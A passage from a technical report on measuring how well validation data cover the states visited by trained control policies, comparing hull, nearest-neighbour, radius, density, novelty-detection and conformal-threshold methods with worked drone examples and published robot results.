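Hemez and colleagues used volume instead. The convex hull of a set of experiments is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. In two dimensions it has the shape of a rubber band stretched round them. Their metric is:

hull coverage = volume of the hull / volume of the operating domain

In 2011, Stull and others at Los Alamos drew a separate region around each experiment, with an expert deciding how large each region should be. They divided the volume of the union of these regions by the volume of the domain.

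Atamturktur, Egeberg and colleagues (2015), in *Defining coverage of an operational domain using a modified nearest-neighbor metric*, judged these metrics against four criteria. Coverage should improve whenever someone runs an experiment at a new setting in the domain. Clustered experiments should score worse than the same number spread out. The metric should separate interpolation (predicting inside the hull) from extrapolation (predicting outside it). It should also be objective, so that two experts get the same answer. None of the three older metrics met all four criteria, so Atamturktur and colleagues designed a modified one.

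| Metric | New experiment always helps | Clustering scores worse | Separates interpolation from extrapolation | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to nearest experiment | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hull volume | no | no | yes | yes |
| Union of regions | partly | partly | no | no |
| Modified nearest-neighbour | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Mean distance doesn't separate interpolation from extrapolation because it ignores whether a point is inside or outside the hull. Hull volume depends only on the outermost experiments. Egeberg demonstrated this on a model of how an aluminium alloy deforms, adding simulated experiments in ten batches. Hull coverage did not change between the fifth batch and the ninth because every new experiment fell inside the existing hull. The coverage given by the union of regions depends on how wide the expert makes each region. In the same example, regions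 45% as wide as the domain in each direction covered all of it after six batches, while regions 25% as wide covered only 80% after ten.

The modified metric keeps the mean distance and adds a penalty for extrapolation. If hᵢ is the distance from grid point i to the hull, which is zero for points inside it, then:

modified mean distance = [(d₁ + h₁) + (d₂ + h₂) + … + (d_g + h_g)] / g

Atamturktur and colleagues then convert this to a score that rises with coverage. They take the reciprocal of the modified distance and subtract the reciprocal of its worst possible value, which occurs when the only experiment is in a corner of the domain. The score runs from zero to infinity, so the plain distance is easier to interpret.

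The modified metric probably isn't objective. Nobody draws regions by hand, but someone still chooses the variables, the limits of the domain and the amount of stretching, and each choice changes the result. Stull's metric also depends on a choice, the region size, but a reviewer can at least see that number and dispute it.

### Averaging over the policy's visits

These metrics treat every part of the operating domain as equally important, which makes sense for a simulator that people might use anywhere in it. For a trained policy, the average should run over the state-action points in the policy's log instead of the grid points. If dᵢ is the distance from the i-th of n logged points to its nearest validation sample, then:

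mean distance over visits = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n) / n

This weights each distance by the policy's occupancy, as the simulation lemma does with errors. Engineers can add the penalty hᵢ as before.

In the five-band drone example, suppose neighbouring bands are one unit apart and every sample sits at the centre of its band. Bands A to D contain validation samples, so their distance is 0. Band E is one unit from band D, so its distance is 1. The mean distance over five grid points, one per band, is 1/5 = 0.2. The policy spends 10% of its time in band E, so the mean over its visits is 0.10 × 1 = 0.1. Band E is also one unit outside the hull, which runs from A to D, so the penalty doubles these means to 0.4 on the grid and 0.2 over visits. If another policy spent 60% of its time in band E, the grid means would stay the same, but the visit means would rise to 0.6 without the penalty and 1.2 with it.

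Real data can show a much larger difference between the whole domain and the part that matters. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, studied nearly half a million records of US airline flights, with variables such as departure delay and time in the air. They counted a point as covered if at least 30 records lay close to it. By this rule, more than 98% of the space of possible values was uncovered, but all 200 randomly sampled test records were covered because nearly all flights have similar values. However, those test records followed the same distribution as the rest of the data, while the states a trained policy visits may not follow the distribution of the validation data.

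Averaging distance over the states the policy visits means dropping two of the four criteria. An experiment at a setting the policy never approaches shouldn't improve the score, and if the policy spends all its time in one corner of the domain, experiments clustered there are better than the same number spread evenly.

Checking logged states instead of grid points also takes much less computation. Egeberg used a grid with four points per variable, which would have about a million points for ten variables. A log of 10,000 states has 10,000 points regardless of the number of variables. Egeberg's computer took 88 seconds to find the volume of 100 overlapping regions in four dimensions and could not do it within an hour in five. Checking whether a logged state lies inside any of the 100 regions takes at most 100 simple comparisons.

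The mean distance alone can be misleading. A mean of 0.1 could come from 10% of visits lying a full unit away and the rest at zero, or from every visit lying a tenth of a unit away, which is probably much less worrying. Reporting the share of visits beyond each of several distances as well helps distinguish these cases.

### Variables and scales

Combining a difference in speed with a difference in angle into one distance requires choosing a scale for each, and that choice can reverse which of two states looks covered. Suppose two of the policy's states, P and Q, have the same nearest validation sample. The operating domain runs from 15 to 40 metres per second and from 0 to 16 degrees angle of attack.

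| Point | Speed (m/s) | Angle of attack (degrees) | Distance in raw units | Distance as a share of each range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation sample | 25 | 4 | – | – |
| P | 35 | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Q | 25 | 12 | 8 | 0.5 |

If engineers use raw units and count anything within 9 as covered, Q is covered and P is not. Dividing by the ranges and using a limit of 0.45 reverses the result. Dividing by the range is more sensible because it gives the same answer in degrees and radians, but it depends on the limits chosen for the domain. Widening the range of angles to 32 degrees cuts Q's distance to 0.25, so Q is covered again without any new data.

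Atamturktur's metrics stretch the axes to try to set the scale on physical grounds. Engineers fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, and use it to estimate how strongly each variable affects the output. If the forces on the drone change much more across the range of angles than across the range of speeds, the angle axis becomes longer and Q moves further away. The scale therefore depends on which output the engineers choose. Egeberg's alloy model predicts a stress and two features of the metal's crystal texture, and the same experiments give a different coverage score for each.

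But the simulator's output cannot be sensitive to anything the simulator leaves out. For the robotic fish, scaling by sensitivity would shrink the tail-beat frequency axis to nothing and could place the policy's flutter right beside the ordinary strokes of the validation runs. With enough validation data, it would be better to scale each variable by how quickly the measured error changes along it. Where data are too sparse for that, engineers have to use physical judgement, and they should probably err on the side of stretching any variable that the simulator treats crudely.

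Including every available variable can make a policy look uncovered when it isn't. In still air, for example, a drone flies north much as it flies south. If the validation flights all went north and heading is one of the variables, a policy that flies south will look far from the data. The action, however, belongs among the variables because the one-step error depends on it. The validation data may cover a drone holding its controls steady at 25 metres per second but not one pulling up hard at the same speed.

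Dividing the distance by a reference distance makes it easier to interpret. Singh took the reference distance from a working walking policy. The ratio has no units, but it still depends on how engineers scale the variables relative to each other.

### Holes inside the hull

Four experiments at the corners of a square domain give 100% hull coverage, even though no experiment was run inside the square. If the square's sides have length 1, its centre is 0.71 from the nearest experiment.

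Flight logs can leave less obvious holes. Suppose a wing's lift is proportional to the angle of attack times the square of the airspeed, and the validation flights are all straight and level, at speeds from 20 to 40 metres per second. If the drone needs an angle of attack of 12 degrees at 20 metres per second, it needs about 5.3 degrees at 30 and 3 degrees at 40. These flights trace a curve, and the hull fills in the area between that curve and the straight line joining its ends. That area includes the point at 30 metres per second and 7 degrees, where the wing produces about 1.3 times the lift needed for straight and level flight. To hold its height there, the drone would have to be in a turn banked at about 40 degrees, and none of the validation flights included a turn.

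The physics can also change within a hull. Egeberg points out that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation assumes the same physics throughout the hull. If a drone has validation samples at an angle of attack of 5 degrees, where air flows smoothly over the wing, and at 25 degrees, where the wing has fully stalled, the hull includes the angles at which the flow breaks away, where the simulator may be least accurate.

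In *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, an interviewer asks simulation consultant William Oberkampf whether validating a model at room temperature, 400 and 800 degrees Fahrenheit validates it for the temperatures in between. Oberkampf answers that engineers have assessed the model's accuracy only at those three points. Accuracy usually differs from point to point because a model's approximations hold better in some conditions than in others. He suggests interpolating the measured error between the points instead of assuming that it is constant. Interpolation is reasonable if the error changes smoothly, but it would fail if a stall occurred between two samples.

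### Hulls in many dimensions

Engineers can use a hull to detect when a policy has gone beyond the range of the data if there are only two or three variables, but with dozens, almost every state falls outside it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. If N points and then one more are drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions, and d is large, the new point almost certainly lies outside the hull of the others unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2) / d. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points.

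A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than all the data in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has a great many directions. The geometric reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains in an appendix. The outermost 5% of the radius holds about 10% of the area of a disc, but 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball.

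Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They described photographs by features taken from a trained neural network and measured what share of test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 randomly chosen features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

Dependence between the variables may not reduce the number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull. In a simulated test, Balestriero and colleagues placed all the data on one winding curve, so that a single number could locate any point. The number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve wound through. It did not grow when the data lay in a flat four-dimensional slice of the space. A drone's logged variables often depend on each other in curved ways, as speed and angle do in level flight, so their dependence may not reduce the number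 of samples much.

Image classifiers often work well on images outside the hull, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside it is a poor indicator of failure. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this, finding that most test samples lie inside the hull of the training samples in the last hidden layer of typical networks. But the paper also found that closeness to the training data was a better guide to accuracy than being inside the hull, so the two studies agree that hull membership is not what matters. Both are about classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about simulators.

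Validation experiments are usually far scarcer than photographs. When Egeberg spread 100 experiments over a domain with ten variables, the experiments' hull filled only 0.3% of the domain. For eight or more variables, Egeberg calculated the modified metric as if the whole domain lay outside the hull. The penalty was added to separate interpolation from extrapolation, and it no longer does so under this assumption.

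Engineers can check whether a hull is still informative by leaving out one validation flight at a time and counting how many of its states fall outside the hull of the other flights. If nearly all of them do, finding the policy's states outside the hull is only weak evidence that the validation data covers them poorly.

### Counting samples within a radius

Asudeh and colleagues use a definition that doesn't need a hull. A point q is covered if:

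number of samples within distance ρ of q ≥ k

For a policy, the uncovered share is the fraction of its visits with fewer than k validation samples within the radius ρ. With k = 1, this is the fraction of visits that fall outside Stull's union of regions, if those regions are round and equal in size. A larger k guards against relying on one odd measurement. Asudeh and colleagues suggest about 30, based on a rule of thumb in statistics that recommends 20 to 50 samples. As with cells, consecutive rows of one flight log shouldn't count as separate samples.

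Both numbers matter a great deal. In the five-band example, the uncovered share can be anything from 0 to 0.40:

| Radius | k = 1 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a unit (same band only) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| One unit (includes neighbouring bands) | 0 | 0.10 |

With the larger radius and k = 1, band E counts as covered because the ten samples in band D are close enough. But nobody has flown in band E, and distances alone can't show whether behavior in band D predicts behavior in band E, because that depends on the physics of the wing. NAFEMS notes that no single metric yet establishes how far from the validation data is too far.

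Asudeh and colleagues give a formula for choosing the radius when nothing better is available. They rescale every variable to run from 0 to 1, and ask how large a ball would have to be to contain ck samples if the n samples were spread evenly. In d dimensions, the answer is:

ρ = (1/√π) × (c × k × Γ(d/2 + 1) / n)^(1/d)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and c is a safety margin, typically 2. For 200 samples and k = 20, the radius is 0.25 with two variables, a plausible neighbourhood. It grows to 0.78 with ten variables and 1.11 with twenty, where two states at opposite ends of the speed range would count as neighbours if their other 19 variables matched. The formula is therefore unsuitable for a small set of flights with many variables. It makes more sense to base the radius on the distance over which the simulator's error is likely to stay similar, although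 that choice is harder to defend with a formula.

The other method is to adjust the radius until a chosen share of the space, such as 10%, is uncovered. This finds the emptiest regions, but it can't measure how much of the space is uncovered because the user chooses that share in advance.

On 900 records of a Danish road network, even a grid with the best cell size counted as covered more than 58% of the points that the radius rule counted as uncovered. The comparison used the radius rule as the standard, so this result shows how far the two methods can disagree, not that the grid was wrong.

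A model's predictions can be badly wrong at uncovered points. In another test on the same network, the researchers removed the training records from one patch of the map and fitted models to predict altitude. The mean squared error in the patch was 715, compared with close to zero overall, and it fell to 29 once they put the records back. They had chosen a patch where altitude varied a lot, and they stress that a model may do perfectly well in an uncovered region. Filling a gap in validation data reveals the simulator's error there but, unlike filling a gap in training data, does not reduce it.

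### What DataEval measures

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has funded a tool that uses this kind of coverage. DataEval (2026) is an open-source Python library for checking the data sets behind computer-vision systems, and test engineers are among its intended users. A neural network first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar images end up close together. The library then finds the distance from each image to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same data set, with k = 20 by default. (This distance is also a rough density estimate, since it is small where images are crowded.)

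DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* describes two ways to decide which images are uncovered. The "naive" method uses the radius formula above with c = 2. The "adaptive" method, which is the default, flags a fixed percentage of all images as uncovered, choosing those with the most distant neighbours. That percentage is 1% unless the user changes it, so the method flags 100 images in a set of 10,000, however varied the set is.

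Both methods compare a data set with itself, which is useful for finding rare images that deserve a closer look. Neither can flag a region that contains no images. If every image was taken during the day, for example, neither method can detect that night is missing. For the same reason, running the tool on the 200 validation samples in the drone example would reveal nothing about band E.

To measure how well validation data cover a policy, engineers would have to count the validation samples within a fixed radius of each state-action point in the policy's log, then report the share of points with fewer than k such samples. They would need to set the radius before anyone looks at the log, instead of using a fixed percentage. A drone's speed and angle are already numbers and need no embedding. If the policy acts on camera images, the result will also depend on the network that produces the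 embeddings, and DataEval warns that a poor one gives misleading coverage scores.

DataEval's coverage tool rescales its input to run from 0 to 1. Engineers have to fix the scale once and apply it to both the validation data and the states the policy visits. If they rescale each set separately, speeds of 10 to 30 metres per second in the validation flights and 30 to 60 under the policy will both run from 0 to 1, and the two sets may look almost identical.

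Other parts of DataEval already compare two data sets. Its neighbour-based novelty detector scores each new sample by its average distance to its nearest neighbours in a reference set, ten of them by default. If the validation data is the reference set and the policy's log supplies the new samples, the average score is close to the mean distance over visits. DataEval's drift detector uses similar distances to test whether a second data set lies further from the reference set than expected, and returns a p-value. The p-value is less useful here because a long log can make even a trivial difference statistically significant, and it does not measure the share of time the policy spends in uncovered states.

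## Can density and novelty estimates recognise unfamiliar states?

Counting validation samples within a fixed radius gives full weight to a sample just inside the radius and none to one just outside it. Density estimates avoid this jump by giving nearer samples more weight. Novelty detectors use a neural network trained on the validation data and measure its error on some task at a new point. Both methods score each state-action point in the policy's log, and engineers choose a threshold beyond which they treat a point as unfamiliar.

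### Density estimates

Kernel density estimation places a small bump, called a kernel, on every sample and adds up the bumps. For n samples with d variables, the density at a point x is:

density(x) = [K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − xₙ)/h)] / (n × hᵈ)

K is the shape of the bump and h, the bandwidth, is its width. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Domain of Machine Learning Models using Kernel Density Estimates*, used this method to judge when a model's predictions about materials are trustworthy. They first rescaled every variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that one bandwidth would suit them all. Their kernel is proportional to 1 − (distance/h)² and is zero beyond h. They then converted the density to a score between 0 and 1:

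dissimilarity(x) = 1 − density(x) / (highest density at any sample)

In the five-band drone example, where neighbouring bands are one unit apart, a bandwidth of 1.5 gives band D a dissimilarity of 0.80 and band E 0.96. A bandwidth of 1 raises these to 0.90 and 1. Schultz and colleagues let software choose the bandwidth from the spacing of the samples. Neither this method nor the radius formula accounts for the physics.

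Another drawback of the score is that it measures the share of the data near a point rather than the amount. If engineers flew 900 more samples in band A, band D's dissimilarity would rise from 0.80 to 0.97, even though its ten samples would measure the simulator's error there just as well as before. Multiplying the density by n gives a better measure of coverage.

Nearest-neighbour density fixes the number of samples and measures how far away they are. If r is the distance from x to its k-th nearest sample, and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, then:

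density(x) ≈ k / (n × V × rᵈ)

Ranking states by this density is the same as ranking them by r, so many detectors use r directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) does this for images, after scaling every embedding to length 1. Scaling raw flight variables this way would be a mistake, because it keeps only the ratios between them. A speed of 20 metres per second at 4 degrees and a speed of 40 at 8 degrees would become the same point. Engineers also have to choose k. As with the radius rule, a larger k reduces the effect of stray samples, but it makes a region with fewer than k samples look empty.

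Both estimates get worse with more variables. A 10% error in r changes the nearest-neighbour density by a factor of 1.2 with two variables and 6.7 with twenty. Kernel estimates get worse because samples are farther apart. If the variables are independent and standardised, two random states are typically √(2d) apart, which is 2 units with two variables and 6.3 with twenty. With twenty variables, a kernel that reaches only 2 units would give nearly every state, familiar or not, a density of zero, and a much wider kernel blurs distinct regions together.

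A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a reversible transformation f from the data to simple bell-shaped noise. It gives the density as:

log density(x) = log noise density at f(x) + log |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches space around x. Training raises the average log density that the flow assigns to the validation data. Engineers must choose the network's design and when to stop training. If held-out flights score far lower than the flights used for fitting, the flow has probably memorised the fitting data.

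Flows can work with dozens of variables. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) compared a simple flow with 13 other detectors on 47 tables of data, most with fewer than 100 variables. On average, the flow gave a random anomaly a lower density than a random normal record 86% of the time, the best result of any method. A nearest-neighbour density method scored 82%. However, Kim and colleagues tuned every method using results on the same tables, including the anomalies, which engineers cannot do without labelled examples of unfamiliar states.

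Pseudo-counts convert a density into an equivalent number of samples. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, devised them for agents exploring video games, where almost every screen is new. The method takes the probability ρ that a density model gives to a state, trains the model on one more copy of that state, and takes the new probability ρ′. Then:

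pseudo-count = ρ × (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Band D has 10 of 200 samples, so a model that only counts samples would give ρ = 0.05 and ρ′ = 11/201, and the formula would return a pseudo-count of 10. A model that generalises between similar states can give a positive pseudo-count to a state with no samples.

The pseudo-count formula works only if training on a state raises its probability, and *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the model must also learn more slowly as data accumulate. Even then, a pseudo-count of 10 shouldn't be read as ten samples. In the game Freeway, Bellemare and colleagues found that pseudo-counts rose with the real counts but were only a fraction of them, and the fraction differed between states. With many variables, pseudo-counts are as unreliable as the density model used to compute them, and *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic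 motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) calls them hard to approximate in practice.

### Reconstruction, imitation and disagreement

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. The score is the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version:

reconstruction error(x) = |x − rebuilt x|²

An autoencoder learns to compress its training inputs into a short code and rebuild them from it, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar input. The length of the code is the main setting to tune. In the straight and level flights described earlier, speed determines the angle of attack, so a code of one number is enough. A banked turn at 30 metres per second and 7 degrees lies off the curve relating the two, so the autoencoder would rebuild it badly, even though it lies inside the hull of the data. With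 a code of two numbers, the network could learn to copy any speed and angle, and the error would be small everywhere. Even with a code of one number, the network might correctly extend the curve to 45 metres per second and so give a low error at a speed that nobody has flown.

Autoencoders can handle images, where kernel density estimates work very poorly. But an autoencoder's reconstruction error is usually an average over all the input variables, so one unusual variable among thousands hardly affects it.

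Random network distillation also relies on a network's failure to generalise. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced the method, which uses two networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary. The second, the predictor, learns to imitate those outputs on the training data. For a state s and action a, the score is:

novelty(s, a) = |predictor(s, a) − target(s, a)|²

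In a test on images, the predictor's error on new examples of a class fell as the number of training examples of that class rose. The main objection, also given in the paper, is that a powerful enough training method could find a predictor that imitates the target everywhere, leaving no error to detect.

This is why the sizes of the networks matter. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) found that a predictor larger than its target sometimes imitated it too well on unfamiliar inputs. An earlier study, whose code used a predictor two layers smaller than the target, had concluded that the method could not distinguish new actions from familiar ones. Nikulin and colleagues made the two networks the same size and found that the method distinguished them well, though they couldn't confirm that size explained the difference in results.

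Random network distillation doesn't need to estimate a density, so it is easy to apply to large inputs, but its scores have no natural unit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the score is not a visit count, and that how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on training details. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) found the scores inconsistent and proposed using several random targets, which adds a form of pseudo-count.

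An ensemble is a set of models that learn the same task from different random starting points. For coverage, each of M models would learn to predict the next state from real flight data, and the score would be the spread of their predictions:

disagreement(s, a) = [|p₁ − p̄|² + … + |p_M − p̄|²] / M

Here p₁ to p_M are the models' predictions and p̄ is their mean. Training makes the predictions agree where data are plentiful, but they may diverge where data are missing. The models may also agree and all be wrong, as models of the robotic fish could if tail speed were their only input. They must be trained on the real data, because an ensemble trained on the simulator's output would measure familiarity with the simulator.

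Engineers must choose how many models to include in an ensemble and how to make them differ. An ensemble can handle the same large inputs as its individual networks, but each added network requires more computation. Nikulin and colleagues report that some reinforcement learning methods use up to 500 networks, although those networks estimate future scores rather than next states.

### Scoring the action with the state

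Suppose the pilots in the validation flights never moved a drone's elevator, the hinged surface that pitches its nose, more than 4 degrees from neutral, and their commands had a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. A policy learns to alternate between commanding 15 degrees up and 15 degrees down, switching at every control step, 50 times a second. The drone is too heavy to respond before the next command cancels the last, so its speed, angle of attack and pitch rate all stay within the ranges in the validation logs.

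Every visited state would count as familiar if the score used states alone. But nobody has measured how the real elevator responds to the policy's commands, and the simulator may move it instantly. When the score also includes the action, each command is more than 7 standard deviations from the nearest validation sample.

Adding the action to a long list of state variables may not be enough to detect unusual actions. With 30 independent, standardised state variables, two random states are about 7.7 apart, and a difference of 3 standard deviations in the action increases that distance only to 8.3. Engineers can give the action more weight in the distance, or divide the joint density of state and action by the density of the state alone, which shows how unusual the action is in that state.

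Nikulin and colleagues tested whether random network distillation can detect new actions in familiar states. They took recorded states from a simulated walking robot and replaced the actions with random or slightly altered ones. The method's novelty scores rose with the size of the change, and separated the recorded actions from the replacements about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks did.

### From a score to a share of visits

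*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes setting a threshold by sorting the nearest-neighbour distances of the reference samples and cutting off the top few per cent. This can go wrong with flight logs because a state's nearest neighbours are usually the rows recorded a fraction of a second before and after it. The distances are therefore tiny, and a new flight may look unfamiliar even if it repeats an old one.

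Working with whole flights is safer. Engineers fit the score on some validation flights and keep others for calibration. They record the highest score, or peak, in each calibration flight. For n calibration flights and a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the peak with rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses peaks this way to limit how often a robot's successful runs raise an alarm. The general method is called conformal prediction.

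With 19 calibration flights and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold has rank 20 × 0.9 = 18, which makes it the second-highest peak. The peak of a new flight of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. A rate of 5% requires at least 19 calibration flights, and 1% requires at least 99. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction for a finite number of runs, so it treats its false-alarm rate as approximate.

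In an invented example, engineers have 60 validation flights with 100 logged states each. They fit a nearest-neighbour score on 21 flights and use another 19 to set the threshold. They take the highest score from each of those 19 flights and set the threshold at the second-highest of these, which is 2.4. They use the remaining 20 flights to measure how many states exceed 2.4 when there is no shift.

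| | Validation flights kept back | Policy's simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 200 |
| States | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| States beyond the threshold | 24 (1.2%) | 3,000 (15%) |
| Runs with any state beyond it | 2 (10%) | 120 (60%) |

If the policy had flown just like the validation pilots, about 1.2% of its visits, or 240, would still have exceeded the threshold. The other 2,760 visits above the threshold, or 13.8%, are the effect of the shift. The 1.2% is rough because it comes from only two flights. Engineers should probably report the whole 15% as the uncovered share, since the validation data is thin in all of these states, even those the pilots occasionally visited.

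The uncovered share depends on the chosen false-alarm rate. At 5%, the threshold rises to the highest of the 19 peaks. If that peak is 3.1 and only 1,400 of the policy's visits lie beyond it, the uncovered share falls from 15% to 7%. A stricter limit on false alarms therefore makes coverage look better, and so can a single odd calibration flight. As with a grid or a radius, engineers should fix the rate in advance and also try one or two others.

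*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves its false-alarm limit only for runs that follow the same distribution as the calibration runs. That condition suits a coverage measurement, which needs a baseline without shift. But the limit doesn't show how many unfamiliar states the score misses, since even random scores would satisfy it. One check is to leave a whole class of flights, such as all the turns, out of both fitting and calibration, and see whether the score flags them.

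### When unfamiliar images look more likely

Density models can fail badly on images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The flow gave the house numbers a higher likelihood (here, a higher density) than new photographs of animals and vehicles, the opposite of what the researchers expected. It averaged 2.39 bits per dimension on the house numbers and 3.46 on the new photographs of animals and vehicles, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap corresponds to a density ratio of about 2 to the power of 3,300.

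The same failure appeared in two other kinds of generative model, and when the training images showed clothing and the test images showed handwritten digits. It was not symmetric, because a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to images of animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

Researchers have since offered several explanations, which are mostly compatible:

- **The densest point may be unusual.** In a bell-shaped distribution with 100 standardised variables, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie about 10 units away from it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. This caught several of the difficult cases.
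- **High density can occupy almost no volume.** Suppose 0.1% of the probability is squeezed into an interval of width 0.0001, and the rest is spread over a width of 1. The density in the narrow interval is 10, against about 1 elsewhere, yet only one sample in a thousand falls there. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue that simple images occupy such regions. Their remedy accepts an input only if its density is high and the region around it extends in enough directions.
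- **Flows learn the texture of images.** Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar in most images. Changing the network's design to favour content helped.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains why the failure favours simple inputs. Write P for the familiar distribution, Q for the unfamiliar one, H for entropy (a measure of how varied a distribution is) and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model. Then:

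average log density on P − average log density on Q = KL(Q) − KL(P) + H(Q) − H(P)

Even if the model fits P perfectly, so that KL(P) is zero, the right-hand side is negative when Q is much less varied than P and KL(Q) is too small to compensate.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, base a remedy on this formula. They add noise to each test image, adding more the less the image resembles any stored training image, and then compute the noisy image's likelihood. The method worked on ten pairs of data sets, but it worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. Most of the recognition therefore seems to come from the comparison with stored images, which is a nearest-neighbour method.

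Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic problem, which applies even with one variable and a perfect model. Density depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the density of a drone's validation data is 0.03 per metre per second at a speed of 20, and 0.04 at 40, so that 20 looks less familiar. Aerodynamic forces depend on speed squared, so an engineer might reasonably use that as the variable instead. This divides each density by twice the speed, giving 0.00075 at 20 and 0.0005 at 40. Now 40 looks less familiar, although the data are the same. (The ratio of two densities, used in importance weighting, avoids this because the same factor divides both.)

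### Does the failure affect flight logs?

Kim, Phee and Yoon found that the failure was rare in their 47 tables. They attribute this to the tables having fewer variables and weaker correlations than images. A drone's speed, angles and control positions resemble such a table more than a photograph, although flight variables can be strongly correlated.

Simulated logs may bring the problem back, because simulators often leave out sensor noise and vibration. Suppose a real log has 50 independent, standardised variables whose variation is mostly noise, and a flow has learned their bell-shaped density exactly. The log density is then a constant minus half the sum of the squared values. For a typical real state, the squares sum to about 50, so its log density is about 25 below the maximum. A noise-free simulated state that is 5 standard deviations from the mean in one variable and average in the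 other 49 is only 12.5 below the maximum. The flow therefore assigns this state a much higher density than a typical real one, even though a real drone would almost never be so far from the mean in that variable.

Nearest-neighbour distance fails in the same way, because the simulated state is about 8.7 from a random real sample, while two real samples are about 10 apart. Flagging unusually high likelihoods would catch the simulated state, but would also flag every noise-free state in ordinary cruise. Engineers could add realistic noise to the simulated log before scoring it, or filter both logs in the same way. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommends comparing a complex density model with a plain multivariate normal distribution, which is an easy extra check.

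### Results on robots

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, compared several scores on a two-armed robot that a human operator controlled remotely to plug in cables at a data centre. They trained a world model, which is a learned simulator, on 83 normal runs. One of the scores was the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. They set thresholds on 7 normal runs, aiming to accept 85% of normal runs, and tested on 7 other normal runs and 9 failures, mostly dropped cables. They averaged the results over 32 ways of splitting the normal runs.

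| Score | Normal runs accepted | Failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 88% | 95% |
| World model's prediction error | 88% | 88% |
| Flow-based score | 87% | 91% |
| Distance to nearest normal embedding | 81% | 55% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 81% | 46% |
| Random numbers | 55% | 26% |

The top three methods are too close to rank with so few runs, but reconstruction error and plain distance did clearly worse. A detector using random numbers accepted only 55% of normal runs, far below the target, which Ward and colleagues attribute to the small number of runs.

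*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the flow-based score, which transforms an observation into noise and measures the squared length of the result. This avoids a term in the full density that is hard to estimate with many variables. In the paper's own tests on simulated tasks, this score and random network distillation were the two most accurate of the nine methods. The flow-based score ignores the action, so it could miss a case like the elevator commands.

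Xu and colleagues also tested robots folding and wiping with towels under new conditions, such as a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones. Thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly all the successful runs. Resetting the thresholds using successful runs under the new conditions helped. *SAFECAST* (2026) likewise finds that including deliberately altered conditions in training and calibration can improve failure detection. Adjusting a detector this way makes sense for an alarm that should sound only when the robot is failing, but it would be a mistake for measuring coverage, because it would treat the new conditions as familiar even though nobody has validated the simulator under them.

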